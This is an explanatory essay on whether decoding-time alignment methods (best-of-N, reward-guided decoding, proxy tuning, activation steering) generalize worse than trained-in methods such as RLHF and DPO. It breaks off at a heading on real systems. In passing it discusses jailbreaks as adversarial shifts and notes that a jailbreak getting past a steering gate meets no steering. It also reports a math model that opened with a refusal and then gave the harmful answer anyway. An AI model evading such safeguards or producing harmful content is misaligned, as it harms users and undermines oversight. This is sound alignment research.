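# Does decoding-time alignment generalize worse than trained-in alignment?

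## What is compared, and how performance off distribution is measured

A large language model generates text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. For chat systems, alignment means getting the model to behave as people want, for example by answering their questions and refusing to help with a poisoning. Trained-in alignment changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, before anyone uses it. Decoding-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model generates text. Much of the literature calls this inference-time alignment, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes as steering "a frozen base model during decoding". The base model is the model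 developers start from, which may already have been fine-tuned.

Decoding-time alignment has practical advantages. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists lower computing costs, less need for labelled data and the freedom to switch objectives without retraining. These advantages would matter little if the good behaviour disappeared as soon as users' prompts differed from the kind used to fit the method. This mismatch between the inputs used for fitting and those met in use is called distribution shift. Whether it harms decoding-time alignment more than trained-in alignment is an empirical question that is easy to answer badly.

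### The training methods

Language modelling rests on one formula, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the weights so that this product is high on a vast body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with the same loss function on a much smaller set of example responses, so the model learns to imitate them token by token.

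A reward model scores whole responses by how much people would prefer them. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer that outputs a single number to a language model, then training it on pairs of responses in which an annotator has marked the better one. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores. This probability equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

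Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts that score to work in training. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer shifts the weights towards what scored well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as maximizing

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

for prompts x and responses y. Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. The penalty is there partly because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from, and a model that drifts too far will start collecting scores that mean nothing. So a reward model has a home distribution of its own, and any method that leans on one is exposed when the text leaves it.

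Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the same paper introduced, trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair it lowers the loss

−log σ( β log [π(better | x) / π₀(better | x)] − β log [π(worse | x) / π₀(worse | x)] )

which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against the starting model. The ratio π/π₀ does the job that the reward score did in RLHF.

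LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, determines which parameters training changes, and developers can combine it with any of the objectives above. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns an update BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the trainable share could be as little as 0.01%.

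### Sorting the methods

An alignment method is decoding-time if its effect disappears when everything that runs alongside the model during generation is removed, and trained-in if the effect remains. Best-of-N, which samples N responses and returns the one a reward model scores highest, is clearly decoding-time, because removing the reward model leaves only ordinary samples from the base model.

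A decoding-time method can still depend on a lot of training. The survey by Pan and colleagues has "training-free" in its title, but the methods it lists under decoding use reward models, small aligned models that guide larger ones, and guidance vectors extracted to adjust a model's internal activations. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a technique in which an aligned model and its reference version together supply a token-by-token reward for a third, unaligned model. Each of these parts was fitted to some data and can fail away from that data. Decoding-time and trained-in alignment therefore differ in where the learned information is stored and how it acts on the output.

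It is more sensible to class LoRA as trained-in than as decoding-time, because its update changes the weights and, once merged, leaves nothing running beside the model. *BaLoRA* (2026) treats merging as the normal arrangement at inference. Read literally, however, the rule would make LoRA a decoding-time method, since a developer can keep the update BA in a separate file and, as Hu and colleagues point out, subtract it after merging to recover the original weights. Activation steering, which edits the model's internal activations during generation, is also a borderline case. Adding one fixed vector at one layer for every token is arithmetically the same as changing a bias term there, but steering counts as decoding-time because researchers apply it during generation and can adjust its strength or turn it off. Because simple algebra can move a method from one category to the other, the distinction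 should not be used to explain much by itself.

### Four kinds of shift

"Unfamiliar input" covers at least four situations.

- New topics or tasks. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles.
- Later turns of a conversation. By the tenth turn the prompt contains nine of the model's own replies, so a small lapse early on becomes part of the input for everything after it.
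- Longer contexts. A user can paste a hundred pages in front of a single request. There is no back-and-forth here, but a great deal of other text now stands between the instructions and the answer.
- Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, which somebody has written or searched for in order to get a harmful response. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain one.

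Evidence on related questions suggests that a method that holds up under one of these may not hold up under the rest. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to natural variation in photographs. Those are old vision models, but Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, found something similar in language models. They fine-tuned two model families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, tested them on seven other datasets for the same task, and removed the part of each result that performance on familiar inputs already predicted. The remainder showed no pattern, since scores on two test sets could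 rise and fall together for one model and move in opposite directions for another. One model scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar set and 49.7%, about chance, on another. The study covers a single task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it cannot settle how refusals or tone behave, but it does mean that anyone who infers jailbreak resistance from a test on new topics needs to justify the inference.

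### Why the raw gap misleads

The obvious measure is the generalization gap, which is performance on familiar inputs minus performance on shifted ones. Kirk and colleagues report it and treat a smaller gap as better generalization, but a method can also have a smaller gap because it performed worse to begin with. Suppose method A produces the wanted behaviour on 90% of familiar prompts and 72% of unfamiliar ones, while method B produces it on 60% and 48%. A's gap is 18 points and B's is 12, even though both methods keep 80% of their performance on familiar prompts and A performs much better on both sets of prompts.

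The ratio can also mislead, because "80% of its effect" is correct only if the base model never shows the behaviour unaided. If the base model already shows it on 40% of both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, A has added 50 percentage points on familiar prompts and 32 on unfamiliar ones, so it keeps 64% of its effect. B has added 20 and 8, so it keeps only 40%, and the same four percentages now favour A.

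Taori and colleagues identified accuracy on the standard test as a confounder in image classification. They proposed measuring how far a model's accuracy on the shifted test exceeds the level expected from its standard accuracy, which they called effective robustness. They also noted that this measure is not enough alone, because an intervention can shrink the drop between the two tests by making the model worse on both. Weak alignment can look robust for the same reason. On one test built from video frames, classifiers trained to resist adversarial noise beat expectation by 6.7 points on average, but the ResNet50 models among them averaged 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than the same network without the defence.

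Reasonable measures can also give different results. Kirk and colleagues found about the same generalization gap for SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 on one set of unfamiliar instructions. But when GPT-4 compared the responses head to head, RLHF and best-of-16 each did roughly 3.5 points better against SFT than they had on the familiar test.

### Matching strength, and the probit line

The remedy is to compare methods when they score equally on familiar prompts. Most methods have a setting that controls their strength. For training it may be the number of steps or the weight of the KL penalty, for best-of-N it is N, and for steering it is the length of the vector. The evaluator adjusts these settings until both methods score, say, 75% on familiar prompts, and only then tests them on unfamiliar ones. If B in the example cannot score above 60% on familiar prompts at any setting, the evaluator has to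 weaken A until it scores 60% too.

Exact matches are hard to hit, and a single match covers only one strength. It is more informative to run each method at many settings and plot the unfamiliar score against the familiar one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, did this for more than 3,000 trained models, mostly image classifiers, and found that on many shifts the points fall on a straight line once both axes have gone through the probit transform:

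Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_familiar)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, where raw percentages bunch up. The intercept a determines the score on new inputs when the score on familiar inputs is 50%. The slope b is how much the transformed score on new inputs rises for each unit gain in the transformed score on familiar inputs. If a = 0 and b = 1, the two scores are equal.

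With a = −0.2 and b = 0.6, a familiar score of 90% predicts 72% on new inputs, and a familiar score of 60% predicts 48%. Methods A and B both lie on this line, so their four scores could come from a single method applied at two strengths. The raw gap between familiar and new scores is 8 points at a familiar score of 50%, 18 points at 90% and 11 points at 99%, although the underlying relationship is the same throughout. A real difference in generalization would appear as two separate lines. If the lines are parallel, the method with the higher line generalizes better at every strength (for a wanted behaviour). If their slopes differ, the lines cross, and the better method depends on how strongly one needs to align the model.

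Miller and colleagues found that changing the training time, the settings or the amount of training data moved models along the same line relating accuracy on distribution to accuracy off it. A straight line explained more than 99% of the variance on several shifts but fit poorly on others. For example, models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

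They use a toy case to show why a line can arise. Suppose two classes of data points are Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ with spread σ, and a linear classifier has weights θ. Its accuracy, after the probit transform, is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). Suppose the shift then multiplies μ by s, multiplies the spread by g, and moves the centres a distance c in a random direction Δ. The transformed accuracy becomes s/g times its old value, plus a term proportional to θ·Δ. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the added term is close to zero and the transformed accuracies before and after the shift lie near a line with slope s/g.

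The argument requires Δ to be independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows θ will choose Δ to point against it, and the extra term then matters a good deal. Jailbreaks are shifts chosen this way, which is a reason not to expect a single line to fit them.

The probit scale is open to doubt even where it fits well. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fitted 66 image models with two straight segments on an ordinary scale and matched the fit of the probit line, so the probit scale's success may be partly luck. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation stays nonlinear after the transform when the data contain spurious correlations, meaning cues that go with the right answer in training without causing it. It is safest to use the line only within the measured range of strengths and to check it again for each pair of test sets.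 *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from image classifiers to unsafe and sycophantic behaviour in language models.

### What a fair comparison has to control

Matching strength deals with one confounder. A comparison of decoding-time with trained-in alignment needs five controls in all.

- Both methods start from the same base model. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on other data sometimes puts a model on a different line altogether, and a difference of that kind would pass for a difference between alignment methods.
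- Both use the same preference data, including whatever went into the reward model, the small tuned model or the steering vector. In the tests by Taori and colleagues, more diverse training data was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) adds that the size of a training set, with its make-up held constant, has no such influence. So equal numbers of examples are no substitute for the same examples.
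- Both have the same strength on familiar inputs, or the researchers fit a whole curve for each.
- Fluency counts in the score. A model pushed hard enough produces broken text, and broken text is rarely harmful, so a judge that looks only for harm will give it full marks. Mukherjee and colleagues throw out any test in which a quarter or more of the responses are degenerate.
- The researchers report the computation spent, in training and per response. Best-of-16 generates sixteen responses to return one, and Kirk and colleagues give that cost as their reason for preferring RLHF in practice even on the summarization task, where best-of-16 scored higher.

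## How decoding-time alignment works

Best-of-N chooses among the base model's finished responses. Reward-guided decoding and proxy tuning change the next-token probabilities as the model writes, and activation steering changes the internal activations from which the model computes those probabilities. Each method relies on an added component that developers fitted to separate data, so how the method generalizes depends a good deal on what that component is and how much of the text it takes as input.

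Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C. The base model assigns them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. For now, each response is a single token, so scoring a token is the same as scoring a response.

### Best-of-N

Given a prompt x, a reward model r and N independent responses y₁, …, y_N from the base model π₀, best-of-N returns

y* = argmax r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

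With N = 2 in the example, the system returns A only if both draws are A, which has probability 0.6² = 0.36. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. It returns B with the remaining probability, 0.45. With N = 4, the probabilities are about 0.13 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.34 for C.

Only the order of the rewards matters. If the reward model scored C at 100 instead of 2, every number in the last paragraph would stay the same. So it does no harm here if the reward model's scores drift up or down on unfamiliar prompts, provided it still ranks the responses correctly.

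Best-of-N can only return responses that the base model generates. Suppose only 1% of the base model's responses to an unusual prompt are acceptable. Sixteen samples will then include an acceptable one about 15% of the time. The other 85% of the time, even a perfect reward model could not select an acceptable response. Best-of-N can therefore fail on new prompts even when the reward model is accurate.

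The same limitation keeps the output close to the base model. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use the bound

KL(best-of-N ‖ π₀) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

which comes to 0.6 at N = 4, 1.8 at N = 16 and 2.9 at N = 50. They confine their experiments to divergences below 10, because models beyond that point show clear signs of overfitting the reward. N would have to be about 60,000 before the bound reached 10.

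The reward model is the part exposed to distribution shift, but it scores finished responses, which are the kind of text it was trained on.

### Reward guidance, token by token

A system can apply the reward at every token instead of waiting for finished responses. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), short for "alignment as reward-guided search", does this with an ordinary reward model, using four steps for each token.

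1. The base model computes its next-token probabilities, and the system keeps the k likeliest tokens.
2. The system appends each of these candidates in turn to the text so far and runs the reward model on the result.
3. It adds the two scores, with a weight w on the reward: score(v) = log π₀(v | text) + w · r(text + v).
4. It takes the candidate with the highest score (the greedy version) or samples in proportion to the exponentiated scores (the stochastic version).

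At a sampling temperature of 1, the stochastic version draws from a tilted copy of the base distribution:

p(v) ∝ π₀(v | text) · exp(w · r(text + v))

RLHF's objective has an optimum of the same exponential form, taken over whole responses.

In the example with w = 1, multiplying the base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39 gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which raise the average reward from 0.5 to 1.06. The greedy version picks B, which scores −0.20 against C's −0.30, but it would pick C if w exceeded about 1.1. With k = 2, the system would never consider C, because C is the third most likely token.

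With tilting, the size of the rewards matters as well as their order. If the reward model overrates C, giving it 4 instead of 2, the order doesn't change, so best-of-N would behave exactly as before, but the tilted probability of C rises from 0.34 to 0.79. Because the reward is in an exponent, a scoring error of size e multiplies a token's odds by exp(w · e), and the system can make such an error at every token.

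Khanov and colleagues found that with LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, the average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, and that large weights also made responses less coherent with their prompts. They suspect that a large w favours tokens that score well immediately at the expense of the response as a whole. They chose w = 1.5 and k = 10, and found that raising k to 40 made little difference.

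### Scoring unfinished text

In a real response, a single token determines very little of what follows. A response that begins "The first thing to know about cyanide is" could turn into a recipe or a safety warning, and a reward model trained on complete responses may not score that fragment sensibly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* tested ARGS and attributes its poor results to this mismatch. It also criticizes a variant that trains a reward model on fragments by giving each fragment the full response's label. This would teach the reward model that a good first sentence is bad whenever the full response is bad.

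Mudgal and colleagues replace the reward with a value function, which estimates how well the response will turn out:

V(x, y₁…y_t) = the average reward of the finished response if the base model continues from y_t

Their method, controlled decoding, then samples the next token z from

p(z) ∝ π₀(z | x, y₁…y_t) · exp(λ · V(x, y₁…y_t, z))

where λ does the job of w. The arithmetic of the example carries over. If half of the base model's continuations after B earn a reward of 0 and half earn 2, then V is 1 for B, and a λ of 1 gives the same tilt as before.

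Mudgal and colleagues describe two ways to train V. The simpler one, which they adapt from an older method called FUDGE, samples responses from the base model, scores each finished response, and trains V to predict that score from every prefix. The targets are noisy because each prefix is paired with only one of its possible endings, although the noise averages out in principle. The other method, CD-Q, trains V at each point to equal the average of its own estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It uses the actual reward only at the end of a response. Unlike the first method, CD-Q can also train on responses that didn't come from the base model.

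Either way, the learned estimates are rough. On held-out pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward model picked the human-preferred response 71% of the time. The two value functions were right 63% of the time, even though the responses were complete and left no future text to predict. Since guessing gives 50%, their advantage over chance was more than a third smaller than the reward model's, even without the added difficulty of judging partial text.

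Even on familiar prompts, V is used under conditions that differ from its training. Its estimates are for responses that the base model finishes unaided, but in use the guidance continues to the end. Guided text also drifts away from the base model's own samples, so the prefixes V scores become less like those it was trained on. But Mudgal and colleagues used value functions trained with the smallest PaLM 2 model to guide larger PaLM 2 models, without retraining, and this worked about as well as best-of-N. The estimates evidently don't depend on the exact behavior of one model, though all of these models belong to one family.

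Controlled decoding also has a blockwise version, which sits between token-level guidance and best-of-N. The system samples K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats until the response ends. When the reward was response length, six candidates per block matched best-of-50 at about the same divergence from the base model, but length is easy to predict. With the helpfulness and harmlessness reward, token-level guidance improved little on the base model and the blockwise version improved on it substantially, but neither matched best-of-N. Shorter blocks generally did worse. These results fit the view that scores become more reliable as the system generates more text before each choice.

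*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) also searches block by block, but varies the number of candidates from block to block. Earlier reward-guided beam searches used the same number throughout.

### Proxy tuning

Proxy tuning takes its signal from a pair of small language models. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, start with a large untuned model M and a small model that exists in both an untuned and a tuned version. At every token all three models read the same text and output a raw score, or logit, for each word in the vocabulary. The system adds the difference between the two small models to the large model's scores:

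p(v) = softmax[ s_M(v) + α · (s₊(v) − s₋(v)) ]

Here s₊ comes from the small tuned model and s₋ from the small untuned one, and softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Liu and colleagues leave α at 1 in their main experiments. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each of the large model's by a ratio:

p(v) ∝ π_M(v) · [π₊(v) / π₋(v)]^α

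In the three-token example, the large model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the small untuned model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and tuning changes these to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ratios of tuned to untuned probabilities are 0.4, 1 and 2.5. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios and rescaling gives about 0.30, 0.38 and 0.32, close to what the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 produced. The results are close because the logarithms of the ratios are −0.92, 0 and 0.92, and adding a constant to every score leaves a softmax unchanged, so they act as rewards of 0, 0.92 and 1.83 would. Proxy tuning is in effect reward guidance in which the reward for each token is the amount by which tuning raised its log-probability in a small model. Setting α = 2 squares the ratios and raises the probability of C to 0.61.

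The formula implies two kinds of failure on unfamiliar prompts. If tuning did not change the small model's predictions on a prompt, every ratio is 1 and the large model behaves as if untuned, however capable it is. If the small tuned model is confidently wrong, the offset pushes the large model towards the same mistake, unless the large model's own probabilities favour a different answer strongly enough to outweigh it. In both cases, the result depends on how well the small model's tuning generalizes, even though the large model may be ten times its size. The small models also have to predict continuations of text that neither of them would have written.

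In their instruction-following experiments, Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version to guide the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The offset changed the 13-billion-parameter model's top choice for a share of tokens that ranged from 13.5% on arithmetic problems to 24.6% on prompts containing hateful statements. The changes were most frequent at the start of a response and tended to occur in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide", which express the style and stance of an answer more than its facts.

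Choosing the strength α involves a trade-off here too. On a set of misleading questions, the share of truthful answers kept rising as α increased from 0.2 to 2, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, probably because a strongly tuned model declines to answer more often.

All three models must share a vocabulary, since the system adds their scores token by token. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) avoids this requirement for a related method that blends the probabilities of two models. It takes the 50 most likely next tokens from a small aligned model, converts each to a string, and looks the string up in the other model's vocabulary. When the two models come from different families, roughly 12% of the tokens have no single-token counterpart, and the default version drops them.

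A good opening constrains the rest of a response only if the model writing the rest tends to stay consistent with it. Chawla and colleagues blend only the first six tokens and then let the target model continue alone, expecting a response that opens with a refusal to remain a refusal. This failed for a mathematics model, which opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway, so they blended twenty tokens for that model. Liu and colleagues had also found that guiding only the first few tokens had limited effect, because their untuned base models lapsed into endless repetition.

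### Activation steering

Inside a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, each token position has a vector of numbers called an activation. It has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019. The activation passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final result. Activation steering adds one more term at a chosen layer:

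h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is the strength.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, obtain v from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the two prompts to the same length, run the model on each, record the activations at layer l, and subtract:

v = h_l("Love") − h_l("Hate")

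The subtraction removes whatever the two runs have in common. It leaves everything in which they differ, which includes any accidents of the two words chosen. A later method, contrastive activation addition, reduces those accidents by averaging over n pairs:

v = (1/n) · Σ [h_l(positive prompt i) − h_l(negative prompt i)]

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) describe the averaged vectors as more robust. They also list methods that learn v by optimization or take it from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many candidate features. In one evaluation they cite, autoencoder vectors steered less well than differences of averages.

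**Layer.** When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards the subject of weddings, the vector already worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 of 48, and became less effective after that. At layer 6, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. These results don't fully match their statement that the middle layers work best. A plausible reason for the decline is that a late addition leaves few layers to turn a general direction into particular words. In practice, people choose the layer by trying many.

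**Token positions.** Turner and colleagues add the vector only at positions near the start of the prompt, and it affects later tokens through attention, the mechanism by which each position draws on earlier ones. Inference-time intervention, a similar method from the same year, adds the same vector at every position, but only in certain attention heads. Simple classifiers identify these heads by how their activations differ between true and false statements. The choice of positions could matter a great deal in a long conversation, where the start of the prompt may be thousands of tokens back.

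A small steering strength α has little effect, and a large one degrades the text. Most transformers rescale the activation to a standard size before each layer uses it, so a large αv reduces h's share of the result. Suppose h has length 10 and v has length 1 and is perpendicular to h. At α = 5 the sum has length 11.2, and after rescaling h keeps 89% of its former size. At α = 40 it keeps only 24%. Since h carries the information about the preceding text, the model then produces much the same next-token probabilities whatever the context, and the output becomes repetitive or incoherent. The later layers also receive activations unlike any they received in training.

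Turner and colleagues measured this damage when they steered models to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. For OPT, a model family from 2022, steering raised the share of positive reviews that turned negative from 17.5% to 43.2%. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from about 9 to 24. For Llama 3, the share rose from 13.8% to 26.8% and perplexity from 5.8 to 8.6. Even moderate steering can do other damage. Models store many concepts in overlapping directions, so a vector meant for one attribute may shift others, as Ostermann and colleagues point out.

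A fixed steering vector does not depend on the user's text, so it avoids the errors a reward model can make on unfamiliar prompts. But researchers derive the vector from a few prompts, and it may have a different effect when added to activations from a very different prompt. Turner and colleagues hypothesize that a direction such as love versus hate stays approximately the same across a broad class of inputs. Steering generalizes about as far as that hypothesis holds, and Ostermann and colleagues caution that it may not hold uniformly across tasks, layers or models.

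Some variants let the intervention depend on h. Conditional steering multiplies the vector by a gate:

h′ = h + α · g(h) · v

where g might be 1 if a small classifier detects a harmful request and 0 otherwise. This leaves ordinary prompts alone, but the gate is now one more fitted part that has to recognize unfamiliar cases, and a jailbreak that gets past it meets no steering whatever. Projection-based methods write u for v scaled to length 1 and adjust only the component of h along u. Subtracting it gives

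h′ = h − (h · u)u

and setting it to a target c gives h′ = h + (c − h · u)u. An activation that already has the right component stays as it is, which avoids much of the overshoot from a fixed α. The direction u still comes from the original examples.

### Run-time cost

| Method | Extra work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N − 1 further responses and N reward scores | Twice the generation cost at N = 2 (*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025)) |
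| ARGS | k reward-model runs per token | 1.9 times the generation time at k = 10 on a 2.7-billion-parameter model (Khanov and colleagues) |
| Controlled decoding, by token | One value-function run per token | About twice the computation if the value function is as large as the base model (estimate from model sizes) |
| Controlled decoding, by block | K candidates for every block | Similar to best-of-N with N = K (Mudgal and colleagues) |
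| Proxy tuning | Two small-model runs per token | 2.3 to 2.5 times the run time at 13 billion parameters, 1.4 to 1.6 times at 70 billion (Liu and colleagues) |
| Activation steering | One vector addition per steered position | About a millionth of the model's arithmetic (estimate for GPT-2-XL) |

A server can generate the N responses of best-of-N in parallel because they do not depend on one another. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) notes that latency then grows only modestly with N. Parallel generation does not reduce the total computation, though, and the user sees nothing until every response is complete and the reward model has scored them all. Blockwise decoding can show each block as soon as the system has chosen it, so the user can start reading a long response, such as an essay, much sooner.

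ARGS runs the reward model ten times per token, but the reward models in the experiments that produced this surprisingly low figure had at most 350 million parameters, a fraction of the base model's size. In the LLaMA-7B experiments, the reward model was as large as the base model, so the same k adds ten runs of a full-sized model per token.

Proxy tuning slows generation by a smaller factor as the large model grows, because the two small models stay the same size. Based on parameter counts alone, generation should take 2.1 times as long as with a directly tuned model at 13 billion parameters and 1.2 times as long at 70 billion. These estimates are somewhat below what Liu and colleagues measured when they ran the three models one after another. Running the models in parallel brought the time close to that of a directly tuned model, but took three GPUs instead of one. Chawla and colleagues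 report a much higher factor, 4.9 to 5.4 on an 8-billion-parameter model, but they generated three candidates for each answer, so their result does not contradict Liu and colleagues' measurements.

Steering adds almost no computation once the vector exists, and computing the vector takes only two runs of the model per pair of prompts. Most of the work is in searching for a layer and a strength. Turner and colleagues typically tried layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which commercial interfaces generally do not provide, whereas best-of-N needs only the finished text.

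## Theory: when the two approaches coincide and when they part

RLHF and ideal reward-guided decoding have the same target distribution over responses. If both reached it on every prompt, they would generalize identically, so any measured difference between them must come from how real systems miss that target.

### The shared optimum

For a fixed prompt x, RLHF's objective is a sum over all possible responses y:

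J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

To find its maximum, define a tilted copy of the base model,

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for r in the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

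J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) gives a version of this proof, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the tilted form back to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s.

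A decoder can sample from π* one token at a time if it knows the quantity

W(y₁…y_t) = the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the base model's completions of y₁…y_t

It then draws each token with probability

π₀(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) · W(y₁…y_t) / W(y₁…y_{t−1})

When these probabilities are multiplied along a whole response, every W cancels except the first, Z(x), and the last, exp(r(x, y)/β), so the product is π*(y|x). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) starts from this identity and mostly examines what happens when W is only approximately right.

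Controlled decoding only approximates this scheme, because it exponentiates the average reward, whereas W averages the exponentiated reward. In the earlier example, half of the continuations of token B earn a reward of 0 and half earn 2. Controlled decoding with λ = 1 gives B a weight of exp(1) ≈ 2.72, while the RLHF optimum with β = 1 gives it (1 + 7.39)/2 ≈ 4.19. So the two would differ somewhat even with perfect value estimates.

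A soft version of best-of-N draws N responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Jiao and colleagues prove that its output distribution also converges to π* as N grows, provided the reward is bounded. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary best-of-N need not match π* at a finite N.

If a trained model and a guided one both optimized the same reward exactly on every prompt, they would give each response with the same probability, including on jailbreaks. If the reward model overrated a recipe for poison, both would be equally likely to supply it. But RLHF averages its objective over the training prompts, so even perfect optimization in training determines the model's behaviour only on those prompts.

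### Proxy tuning and steering as exact substitutes

Proxy tuning adds the small models' offset, s₊ − s₋, to the large model's logits s_M. If the large model is the small untuned model, then s_M = s₋ and the sum is s₊, so proxy tuning recovers the tuned model's logits exactly. For a larger model, write s_M⁺ for the logits it would have after direct tuning. Proxy tuning gives the same probabilities as direct tuning if, for every token v,

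s_M⁺(v) − s_M(v) = s₊(v) − s₋(v) + c

where c may vary with the context but not with v. In other words, tuning would have to change both models' preferences among tokens in the same way. This could hold for the opening words of a refusal and fail on a chemistry question that only the large model understands.

The identity for steering takes one line. If a layer computes Wh + b, adding a constant vector αv to its output gives

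Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv)

which is the same layer with a different bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this to treat steering as a special case of a weight update. It holds only if the system adds the same vector at every position, so it doesn't cover Turner and colleagues' method, which steers only near the start of the prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, compare steering vectors with BitFit, an older method that trains only biases. BitFit's biases usually act before the residual connection, the shortcut that adds a layer's input back to its output, and steering vectors act after it. The gradients therefore differ, and training the two on the same data may produce different vectors.

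A general weight update changes the layer's output by ΔW·h + Δb, which depends on the input h. A constant vector supplies only the Δb term. Suppose fine-tuning shifts activations by v on harmful requests and leaves them unchanged on harmless ones. If some direction u has u·h = 1 for harmful requests and u·h = 0 for harmless ones, the rank-one LoRA update ΔW = vuᵀ produces this shift. A constant vector must shift both kinds of request equally. At full strength it also pushes harmless requests towards refusal, and at half strength it gives harmful requests only half the shift they need. It also can't push two kinds of prompt in opposite directions, or push harder as a request becomes more dangerous.

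These limits apply to the activations at the steered layer. Later layers are nonlinear, so the same shift can make the model refuse one prompt and leave its answer to another unchanged. A constant vector can therefore affect behaviour more selectively than the algebra suggests, but the selectivity has to come from what the base model already computes.

Steering that depends on h escapes some of these limits. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that such steering can closely imitate weight updates when the changes are small, though in general each can express functions that the other can't. They write a transformer block's output as x + W₂F(x), where x is the block's input and F is nonlinear. Fine-tuning W₂ alters only the second term, while linear steering after the block alters the whole sum. For example, let x be a single number, F(x) the larger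 of x and 0, and W₂ = 1. Fine-tuning W₂ can then produce x + aF(x), which leaves the output for negative x unchanged. Steering can produce b(x + F(x)), whose slope is always twice as steep for positive x as for negative x. This argument keeps F fixed, whereas full fine-tuning would change F as well.

### Where real systems differ

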